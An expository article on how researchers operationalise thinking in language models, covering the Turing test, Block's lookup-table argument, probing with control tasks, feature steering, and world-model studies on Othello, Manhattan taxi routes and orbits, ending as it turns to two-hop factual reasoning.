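# How researchers define and test thinking in language models

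## What it means to ask whether a machine thinks

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Training on an enormous body of writing enables it to answer questions, write software and hold a conversation. Philosophers and computer scientists were arguing about whether a machine could think decades before any machine could talk fluently. Language models have sharpened the argument, because fluent talk was for centuries the standard evidence of a mind. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Descartes held that the apt use of words or other signs was the only reliable outward mark of thought. Programs now routinely use words aptly, so doing so is much weaker evidence of thought than it once was.

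Researchers who still want an answer have to replace the word "thinking" with something they can measure. They often test whether a system builds internal representations of what it deals with, whether it connects related concepts to reach new conclusions, and whether it checks its own answers.

### A solved problem and an unsettled question

Few people now dispute that models can do hard intellectual work. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more: n raised to the power 1 + C/log log n, where C is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had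 disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n to the power 1 + δ pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero.

The construction treats the plane as the complex numbers. The points w and w + u lie one unit apart whenever u has length 1, so a set has many unit distances if shifting its points by many different u's mostly lands on other points of the set. Erdős's grid draws its u's from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. The model drew them from an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems, in which the number of suitable u's grows fast enough for the unit distances to exceed the conjectured limit. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and simplified it. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, report that the model generated the proof in one shot,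 and that people then polished the exposition with the help of OpenAI's coding system. Their simplified version gives an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1; a refinement by Will Sawin, one of the nine, raises the margin to 0.014.

OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, concluded that current models can have original, ingenious ideas and carry them through. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes further and says the model reasons the way a human would. In the same article, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University does not dispute the proof and speaks of "wondrous times", but he suspects that such models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, something closer to pattern matching than to reasoning.

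The model cannot have copied the proof, since no proof existed and most experts believed the opposite result. But nearly all the ingredients were in the literature, and Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ones to earlier number theorists. Admirers who point to the combination and sceptics who point to the ingredients disagree about the process that produced the proof, so another proof of the same kind would do little to settle their disagreement.

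### Turing's test and Block's table

Alan Turing tried to avoid this sort of dispute in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He declined to define "think" by common usage because that would reduce the question to an opinion poll. He considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and must work out which is which while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

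One advantage of the game is that typed messages hide voice and appearance, which have nothing to do with intellect. Another is that the interrogator can raise any subject. Turing also left consciousness out of the test. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had demanded that a machine write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and Turing answered that by this standard nobody could know that other people think either. He granted that consciousness is mysterious but thought people could answer the question about machines without solving that mystery.

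The game, though, measures how closely a machine resembles a person. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes half a minute to add 34957 to 70764 and gets the sum wrong by a hundred. Later in the paper, Turing remarks that a machine programmed to play well would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose. He also conceded that a machine might lose because it thinks very differently from a person. He therefore meant a pass to be enough to judge that a machine thinks, but a failure would be only weak evidence that it doesn't.

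In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) considers the question of whether language models have passed the Turing test badly formed, because there are only various Turing-like tests with different rules and judges. Someone having a friendly chat with a model may think it is intelligent, while an expert who probes it aggressively does not. Rapaport still thinks that Turing was right, and that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people think a system has it. That is a reasonable view of the social consequences, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the system is doing.

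Another objection to the test applies whoever the judge is. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that would satisfy any interrogator. People could type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, since English has finitely many words. A large team of programmers selects all the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and records them on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine would converse sensibly for the whole hour whatever anyone typed, but Block argues that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies is the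 programmers'.

Turing had considered a simpler version of Block's table. He took Jefferson's phrase "an easy contrivance" to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on. He expected that a machine could not be dismissed as such a contrivance if it gave satisfactory and sustained answers under questioning. Block's table also plays back stored responses, but it holds enough of them to pass the questioning.

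One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block himself roughly estimates that an hour's conversation would require 1 followed by 1,500 zeros strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a claim about what intelligence *is* has to hold for every possible machine, buildable or not. A defender of the behavioural test could require the machine to work without storing so many possibilities, but that would be a condition on its inner process, and Block's point is that intelligence depends on that process. Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes the argument in *Behaviorism and psychologism*. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than the nature of its processes.

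Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He does not require the processing to be human. If Martians conversed, traded and made films as people do, but their minds worked on different principles, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His view rules out some processes, but many others may qualify. Block could not say what the qualifying processes share, beyond a certain "richness" that perhaps involves general principles of learning and problem solving.

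Block also sketched a milder case than a table of whole conversations, a hybrid that combines a moderate stock of stored material with a bag of tricks. No language model is such a table, but one trained on much of the internet could be such a hybrid, and test scores are poor at ruling this out. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, cite evidence that solutions to problems from the programming contest Codeforces had leaked into the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4, and that the model did much worse on problems that had not leaked. They think memorisation alone cannot explain everything such models do. They also warn against taking errors as proof that a model lacks an ability, since a person who slips up under a heavy memory load may still have the ability in question, and the same could be true of a model.

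Observers can judge children and animals by their behaviour because they already know a lot about their brains. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, uses this point to criticise a study in which Bubeck, then at Microsoft, and his colleagues gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychology and saw "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child solves a puzzle, the observer already knows from shared descent and direct inspection that the child's brain resembles an adult's. Even a crow's brain has relevant similarities. Without that background, a clever performance could be like that of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to cues from its handler and the crowd. For a language model, the missing background has to come from examining the network itself. This is easier than examining a brain in that a researcher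 can record every number the network computes and change any of them.

### What there is to look at

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and starts again, a process called next-token prediction. During training, software compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in a piece of human writing, and adjusts the model's billions of weights to make that token a little more probable.

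A language model turns text into probabilities for the next token through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. The network first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. One part of a layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions, and another part processes each position separately. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. In the text "The capital of France is", the vector for "is" at the bottom of the stack holds little more than the word's identity and position. By the top, it has to result in a high probability for "Paris". Researchers who look inside models want to know how the layers in between produce this change.

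The common claim that a model "only" predicts the next token describes the model's task but leaves open how the model does it. A model could complete "34957 + 70764 =" by retrieving a stored answer or by adding the numbers, and the prediction would look the same. Millière and Buckner use the term "re-description fallacy" for treating such a description, or an equally accurate one in terms of matrix multiplication, as if it settled what a model can do.

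A chain of thought is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. In 2022, researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when a prompt led them to write out intermediate steps first. These steps can affect the answer because the model processes everything it has written so far when it computes each new token. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to produce a long chain of thought without prompting, usually by reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward, such as correct solutions. The first was OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. Researchers disagree about how closely the written steps reflect the process that produces the answer.

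### Names that assume the answer

Calling a system a "reasoning model" assumes that it reasons. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) called such labels "wishful mnemonics". Programmers who name the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND have assumed what they needed to show, and are likely to be the first people fooled. McDermott suggested naming the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that it implements some part of understanding. Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), extends the criticism to the names of tests. When programs outscored people on a benchmark called the General Language Understanding Evaluation, news outlets reported that a machine had beaten humans at understanding language, although the benchmark did not measure that general ability.

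LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, call a term strategically polysemous when it is used with a narrow technical meaning and a rich everyday one at once. Speakers benefit from the everyday meaning but can retreat to the technical one when challenged. The paper coins the word "glosslighting" for this practice, which doesn't require an intent to deceive, only that the effect is foreseeable and that institutions reward it.

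LaCroix and colleagues trace how "reasoning" changed from a word for text on a screen to a word for a process inside a machine. The 2022 paper that made chains of thought popular used the word for intermediate text that leads to an answer, and explicitly left open whether the network was "actually" reasoning. Its title nonetheless states that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Later technical reports, including those for GPT-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, credited the method with better "reasoning capabilities", which LaCroix and colleagues take to mean better scores on standard benchmarks. The model Qwen 3 has a setting with "thinking" in its name that makes the output longer, although the length of the output does not measure any process inside the machine.

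McDermott's criticism is fair, but it applies only to the words programmers choose. A loop named UNDERSTAND may still implement some understanding. McDermott allowed for this himself, since he considered the programmer guilty only until proven innocent.

It helps to distinguish thinking, reasoning, understanding, and consciousness. *Thinking* is the loosest term and covers almost anything a system does with information about a subject to reach an answer or a decision. *Reasoning* is narrower and means reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another. *Understanding* means grasping what the words are about. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) places it in the relation between language and theory-like concepts that extend beyond the cases they came from, as when a child who once got cotton candy at the zoo expects it on every later visit. *Consciousness*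 means having any experience at all. The 2024 essay takes no position on it, Rapaport excludes it from his cluster of vague terms, and none of the three criteria tests for it.

### Three criteria and their controls

An operational criterion is a measurable condition that stands in for a vague word. It needs a definition of what counts, a measurement that can detect it, and a control, which is a comparison that could show the measurement to be misleading. People tend to skip the control. Millière and Buckner give the example of Michal Kosinski, who tested GPT-3 on stories that psychologists use to see whether children can recognise someone else's false belief. The model did about as well as nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman then supplied the missing control by altering small details of the stories without changing the inference they required, and performance dropped sharply. Block objected to the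 same failing in crude operationalism, which defines intelligence as passing the test and so rules out the possibility that the test is wrong.

No field-wide definition of thinking exists for the criteria to copy. Grzankowski, who is confident that the inner process matters, says outright that he has no full set of necessary and sufficient conditions for intelligence. Nor has any scientific body adopted the three criteria below as a definition. They come from separate lines of research, and in the form required they look like this:

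| Criterion | Definition | Measurement | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal representation | A pattern of activations carries information about something, and the network uses it as information about that thing | A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read the property from the activations | A causal intervention: change the activations during processing and see whether the output changes as predicted |
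| Connecting concepts | The model combines separate facts or rules to reach a conclusion it has not stored | Two-hop questions, which require chaining two facts through an unstated middle item, and familiar rules in unfamiliar cases | Questions on which shortcuts, meaning surface regularities that usually give the right answer, give a wrong one or none |
| Self-checking | The model examines its own answer or steps for errors | The share of errors it finds, and its accuracy before and after the check | Correct answers mixed in with faulty ones, no outside hints, and an equal amount of computation spent on fresh attempts |

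The control in the first row matters because a probe can recover information that the model doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would infer that the pond represents the word, because a system has to use information in order to represent it.

Block's table fails all three criteria. No part of it stands for Aunt Bertha, the imaginary relative whose replies Block's programmers might choose to record, so to change her birthplace throughout the machine's conversations, someone would have to edit every string that mentions it. The table also never combines two strings, and it checks nothing. Yet its output could appear to meet the second and third criteria, because the programmers would have recorded right answers to two-hop questions and could have recorded a few mistakes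 followed by apologies and corrections. Correct conclusions and visible self-correction are therefore stronger evidence of thinking when researchers can also find, inside the network, the intermediate fact or error signal that produced them.

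## Building internal representations

Unlike Block's table, a language model may contain something that stands for a bridge, a street or a planet. Researchers can test this by experiment, but they first have to decide what counts as a representation. In machine learning, the word often just means an activation, and in that sense every network has representations. Philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for an internal state that helps explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task.

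### What an activation has to do

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applied the philosophers' sense of representation to language models. She proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the pattern can, in principle, misrepresent the property. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

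Carrying information is a weak condition for representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that smoke carries information about fire and thermometers carry information about temperature. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a signal carries the information that something is so only if it really is so, which means the information can't be mistaken. Harding wants representations to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. In her hypothetical example, BERT, a language model from 2018, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. A researcher could alter the activation so that it represents "waltzes" as a noun, leaving everything else unchanged. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original activation misrepresented the word.

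*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition about error, on the ground that a list for diagnosing representations doesn't need it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider it redundant for their own purposes, because anything that can mark a sentence as true can also mark a false one as true. That seems right as a point about definitions, but the condition is still useful for designing experiments, because fixing a suspected error and checking whether the output improves is a demanding test.

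Herrmann and Levinstein ask a narrower question than Harding. They want to know whether a model has beliefs, meaning an internal mark of truth or falsehood that it uses to decide what to write. Their conditions are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy and use correspond to Harding's information and use conditions. Coherence means that the marks are consistent. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark its negation as false, and rephrasing a sentence should not change its mark. Uniformity means that the same method of reading the mark works across subjects such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Harding has no counterpart to coherence or uniformity, since she is concerned with properties such as whether a noun is plural.

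The list is longer because an earlier method failed. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that told true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had learned something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Many properties do, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. Coherence alone cannot rule out these properties, because the beliefs of most Westerners may be about as coherent as the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite weak evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction marking truth can differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann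 and Levinstein treat all four conditions as matters of degree and accept that models may have no beliefs in this sense.

### Reading an activation, then changing it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network represents the subject of a sentence as plural. She runs the network on several thousand sentence openings and saves the activation *h* at one layer for the last token of each. She then trains a linear probe, which computes

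p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, and *b* is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b*, but not the network, until p is high for plural subjects and low for singular ones. The researcher then scores the probe on sentences left out of training.

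Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For "The keys to the cabinet", the activation is (1.5, 0.5). The score w·h + b is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is 0.88, so the probe classifies the subject as plural. For "The key to the cabinets", the activation is (−0.5, 0.5). The score is −2, and sigmoid(−2) is 0.12, so the probe classifies the subject as singular, even though the last noun is plural.

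The probe's average loss also gives a lower bound on the information in the activations. If half the subjects are plural, there is one bit of uncertainty about a subject's number before seeing the sentence. If the probe's average loss on new sentences is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number. Harding considers her information condition met when researchers can train a probe with low enough loss.

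However, a good score may reflect the probe's abilities rather than the network's. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an older language network, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as singular noun and plural noun. They also built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

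| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. The control task shows that the probe with the large hidden layer can memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

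The right control depends on which shortcuts the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a chain of thought into another run will correct that run's answer. Copies from early in the chain succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. Probes with the real labels outscored those with shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect score.

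*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the reasoning behind control tasks. It argues that, in information theory, learning the task and extracting the structure are the same thing for a probe, so researchers should use the best probe they can train. On this view, a network's activations carry exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, because processing the sentence cannot add any and, under a mild assumption, doesn't lose any. A strong enough probe would then recover the grammar from these activations whether or not the network did anything with it.

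Harding offers a solution by treating a probe as a stand-in for the layers above the activation, which must read the information if the network is to use it. Those layers presumably don't memorise a random tag for every word, so a probe that can do so is a poor stand-in. This is a good reason to prefer selective probes, but it still concerns only what the upper layers *could* read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property, but a network can encode a property without using it.

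To test whether the network uses the information that the probe found, the researcher edits the activation and lets the network continue. Subtracting 0.8 times *w* from (1.5, 0.5) gives (−0.1, 1.3), which lowers the probe's score from 2 to −2 and p from 0.88 to 0.12. She then checks which verb the network predicts after "The keys to the cabinet", where the correct verb is "are". If it now predicts "is", it was using that information. If it still predicts "are", it either doesn't use the information or reads it in some other way. As a control, she also needs an edit of the same size in a direction that doesn't change the probe's score. Moving the activation to (2.3, 2.1) leaves the score at 2, and it should leave the verb unchanged too.

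Edits can also mislead researchers. The same numbers carry information about many properties, so pushing along *w* may distort something besides the plural. Harding suggests that researchers train probes for those other properties and check that their readings barely change, though nobody can check every property. Later layers may compensate for an edit, or the edit may push the activation so far from its usual range that the network behaves strangely. Researchers also need to know what behaviour a successful edit should produce, which is easy with "is" and "are". Herrmann and Levinstein note that this is harder with beliefs, because true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceitful one, but the two would behave quite differently.

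### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A probe can detect only the properties that researchers choose to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limit. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features and infer what each one represents from the text that activates it. The set can be much larger than the number of entries in an activation because networks appear to store features in superposition, meaning as directions that are not all at right angles to one another. Features stored this way can interfere with each other, but the interference stays manageable as long as few of them are active at once.

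In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main models, and extracted up to 34 million features. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The team gave examples to illustrate the feature's sensitivity, which is how reliably it is active when the bridge is present. It responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had learned from text alone. To test specificity, which is how reliably the bridge is present when the feature is active, they had another model grade how closely samples of text concerned the bridge. The text was almost always about the bridge when the feature was strongly active, but less reliably so when it was weakly active.

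The team then held the feature at ten times its highest normal value while the model answered questions. When asked about its physical form, the model normally replies that it is an AI and has none. With the feature amplified, it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Pushing a model's activations along a direction to change its behaviour is called steering.

The photographs are the strongest evidence because they contain no words, so the word "Golden" cannot be what activates the feature. Amplifying the feature to ten times its normal maximum shows that later layers respond to it as being about the bridge. This is weaker evidence about how the model uses the feature in ordinary conversation, because that level is well outside the range in which those layers were trained.

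### A board game learned from move lists

A network that represents a whole situation, and updates that representation as things change, would be more impressive than one that represents a single thing, such as a bridge. The classic experiments on this used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over lines of their opponent's discs. Each game becomes a list of at most 60 moves, each written as the name of a square.

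In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next move from such lists. They gave the network no information about the board, the two colours or the rules. After training on about 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions. The team then trained probes to read the state of every square from the network's activations. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong, while probes with a hidden layer got fewer than 2 per cent wrong.

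The team then edited the activations so that the probe classified one disc as the other colour. The network's predicted moves changed to ones that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce. Those boards could not have been in the training data, so looking up similar games could not explain the result.

The need for a hidden layer weakened the evidence, because a probe with one can compute much of the answer itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues removed that need in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by classifying each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Linear probes then recovered the board almost perfectly, and adding a single direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation.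 The network had encoded the board in the form most useful for choosing a move. The first linear probes had done poorly because they tested for the wrong property, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a representation.

The network's training data also mattered. Li's team had trained another network on championship games. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, later tested both networks by forcing unexpected legal moves on them. The two had scored about the same on older tests, but now the network trained on random games produced near-perfect games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

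### Good predictions from a bad map

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. They wrote each taxi route as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They then trained models to predict the next direction, using shortest routes, slightly perturbed shortest routes, or random routes that ended at the destination. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and linear probes correctly identified the taxi's current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path between new pairs of points 97 per cent of the time.

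Vafa and colleagues argue that predicting legal moves proves little. Their example is a version of Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high. A program with no representation of the board can pick one of the seven columns at random and make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are almost never full. Their own tests therefore check continuations longer than one move. The compression test uses two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Exactly the same continuations are legal from there, so a model with a coherent map should treat the routes alike. The distinction test uses two routes that end in different places. Some continuation must be legal after one and illegal after the other, and the test checks whether the model identifies it.

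The model trained on random wanderings did well on distinction but scored only 0.50 out of 1 on compression. The other two did badly on both. Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the map implied by the routes of the model trained on wanderings. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that Manhattan doesn't have. To check whether random errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent, and they found similar incoherence in large language models. GPT-4 solved all their seating puzzles when the clues fixed a single arrangement, but it scored 0.21 on compression, where two sets of clues left the same arrangements open.

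A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked the same question about physics. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' orbits from geometry, but Isaac Newton's law of gravitation also explained them and applied to other problems. The team trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly. To test whether it represented orbits in Newton's terms, they trained it a little further on a few examples of a quantity that depends only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, then looked at how it predicted the remaining values. A network that represents orbits in Newton's terms should treat two orbits alike when those masses, positions and velocities are alike, but this one did not.

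One test had the network predict the force of gravity, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Even after further training on true forces, the network predicted new ones poorly. The team then had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. The search gave a different, physically meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when the team applied it to a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions, so the procedure was not at fault.

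The team also tried a smaller version on the language models o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data certainly covered Newton. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 time steps and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so a model had to guess which law was relevant before it could apply it. The models also date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

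Vafa and colleagues suspect that such networks rely on rules of thumb. They trained their own networks on Othello and found signs of this. When they asked a network to write out the board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. The networks also tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same moves. The networks seemed to have recovered only as much of the board as they needed for the next move.

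### The map behind the wrong turns

Work published in 2026 re-examined both cases. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to the form of the input. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network began training with no information about which positions were close together. Training corrected this only in part. Afterwards, the direction in the network's vectors that best tracked position explained about 86 per cent of the variation. A network that represents position this imprecisely cannot work out the distance r, let alone the force.

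Liu and colleagues instead fed the coordinates in as plain numbers, and added random noise to them during training so that the network would learn to recover from small errors. They also varied the number of past positions the network received. Under Newton's law, the last two positions are enough to calculate the next one if the steps are short. When the network received only two positions, linear probes explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force of gravity, but only about 90 per cent of the variation in the dimensions of the ellipse. With 100 positions, the probes did better on the ellipse than on the force. This network apparently used Kepler's approach of fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve, and it made better long-range predictions than the two-position network.

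The architecture does not prevent such networks from learning Newton's quantities, but a network whose training doesn't favor them may perform very well without them. Liu and colleagues used only linear probes, which satisfies the information condition but doesn't show that the network uses the force. Showing that would require changing the force represented inside the network and checking whether the planet's predicted path changes.

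Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, made the corresponding edit to the taxi model trained on random wanderings, which they call TaxiGPT. For each intersection, they averaged the activations recorded there and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in activation space. Using these directions, they could read the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections. They then "teleported" the taxi in the middle of a ride by subtracting the direction for its true intersection and adding the direction for one next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 test cases, the model produced the move that would reach the destination from the new intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8 per cent of the time when they used the directions of random intersections.

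The model's internal representation also includes the streets. Beckmann and colleagues set the position to one intersection, fed in a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct neighbour for 77 per cent of streets. They also found a pair of dimensions that encode the bearing from the taxi to its destination. When they rotated this bearing, the taxi headed the new way. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

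A probe could also recover latitude and longitude from the intersections' directions, explaining 98.8 per cent of the variation. The same procedure explained much less on an untrained network. The team says it has not shown that TaxiGPT uses these coordinates, so they have passed only the information test.

TaxiGPT's internal map is good, but the model makes wrong turns because it misidentifies its position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a space where 244 dimensions account for 90 per cent of the variation, so their directions overlap. On a long ride far from its destination, which almost never happens in training, the signal for the true position weakens and the noise grows. The wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. These errors are not random, which also explains why the earlier control, whose errors were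 random, produced a tidier map than TaxiGPT did.

Beckmann and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis by adding the correct position back after every move. Legal rides rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, success with detours from 63 to 72 per cent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Harding proposed a very similar experiment for misrepresentation, in which researchers correct the activation and see whether the output improves. Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The model placed both routes at the same intersection in every pair, including the 94 pairs on which it failed the test. A low compression score therefore does not by itself show that the map is incoherent.

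The rules of thumb that Vafa and colleagues noticed are also real. For 91 per cent of intersections, the direction lies closest to the average for intersections with the same legal moves. In a smaller network that the team followed through training, this grouping appeared first, and the network later learned to tell apart the intersections within each group. The grouping persists in TaxiGPT and appears to be useful, since a taxi that mistakes one intersection for another with the same exits will still make a legal turn. The same activations therefore contain both an accurate map and a crude classification by exits, so finding one is not evidence against the other.

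This reply holds for only one of the three taxi models. The table combines both teams' results. Its last column shows the number of intersections at which Beckmann and colleagues could read the position at least 90 per cent of the time. This is a stricter measure than average accuracy over all rides.

| Routes used in training | Compression score (Vafa) | Valid routes when one move in ten is a random detour (Vafa) | Intersections read reliably (Beckmann) |
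|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Perturbed shortest | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random wanderings | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The models trained on efficient routes seem to lack a proper map of the city, as Vafa and colleagues said, although both can tell direction. Efficient routes reveal only part of a city's layout. The championship Othello games may have had the same drawback as training data.

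A better internal map doesn't guarantee better navigation, either. Beckmann and colleagues also tested a smaller model trained on random walks. Its map is about as good as TaxiGPT's, but it loses track of its location only a third as often and handles detours better.

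## Connecting facts inside the network

TaxiGPT chooses a turn by combining two things it represents, the taxi's position and the bearing of its destination. Researchers usually test language models for this ability with facts instead of streets. The simplest test is a two-hop question that the model must answer without writing any steps.

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) treats a relation as a function that maps one entity to another. The relation "singer" maps the song "Superstition" to Stevie Wonder, and "mother" maps Stevie Wonder to Lula. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to find r₂(r₁(e)), where e is the song, r₁ is "singer" and r₂ is "mother". The inner result, r₁(e), is the bridge entity, in this case Stevie Wonder, who is not named in the prompt.

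A model allowed to write a chain of thought can write the bridge entity, "Stevie Wonder", before it answers. If it has to answer at once, it must find the bridge entity and look up the second fact in a single pass through its layers.

### Two known facts and a wrong answer

Models often give two facts correctly when asked for each separately, but fail to combine them. Ofir Press and colleagues documented this failure in the GPT-3 models in 2022 and called it the compositionality gap. Researchers measure it as the share of questions a model gets wrong, among those for which it can give every fact involved.

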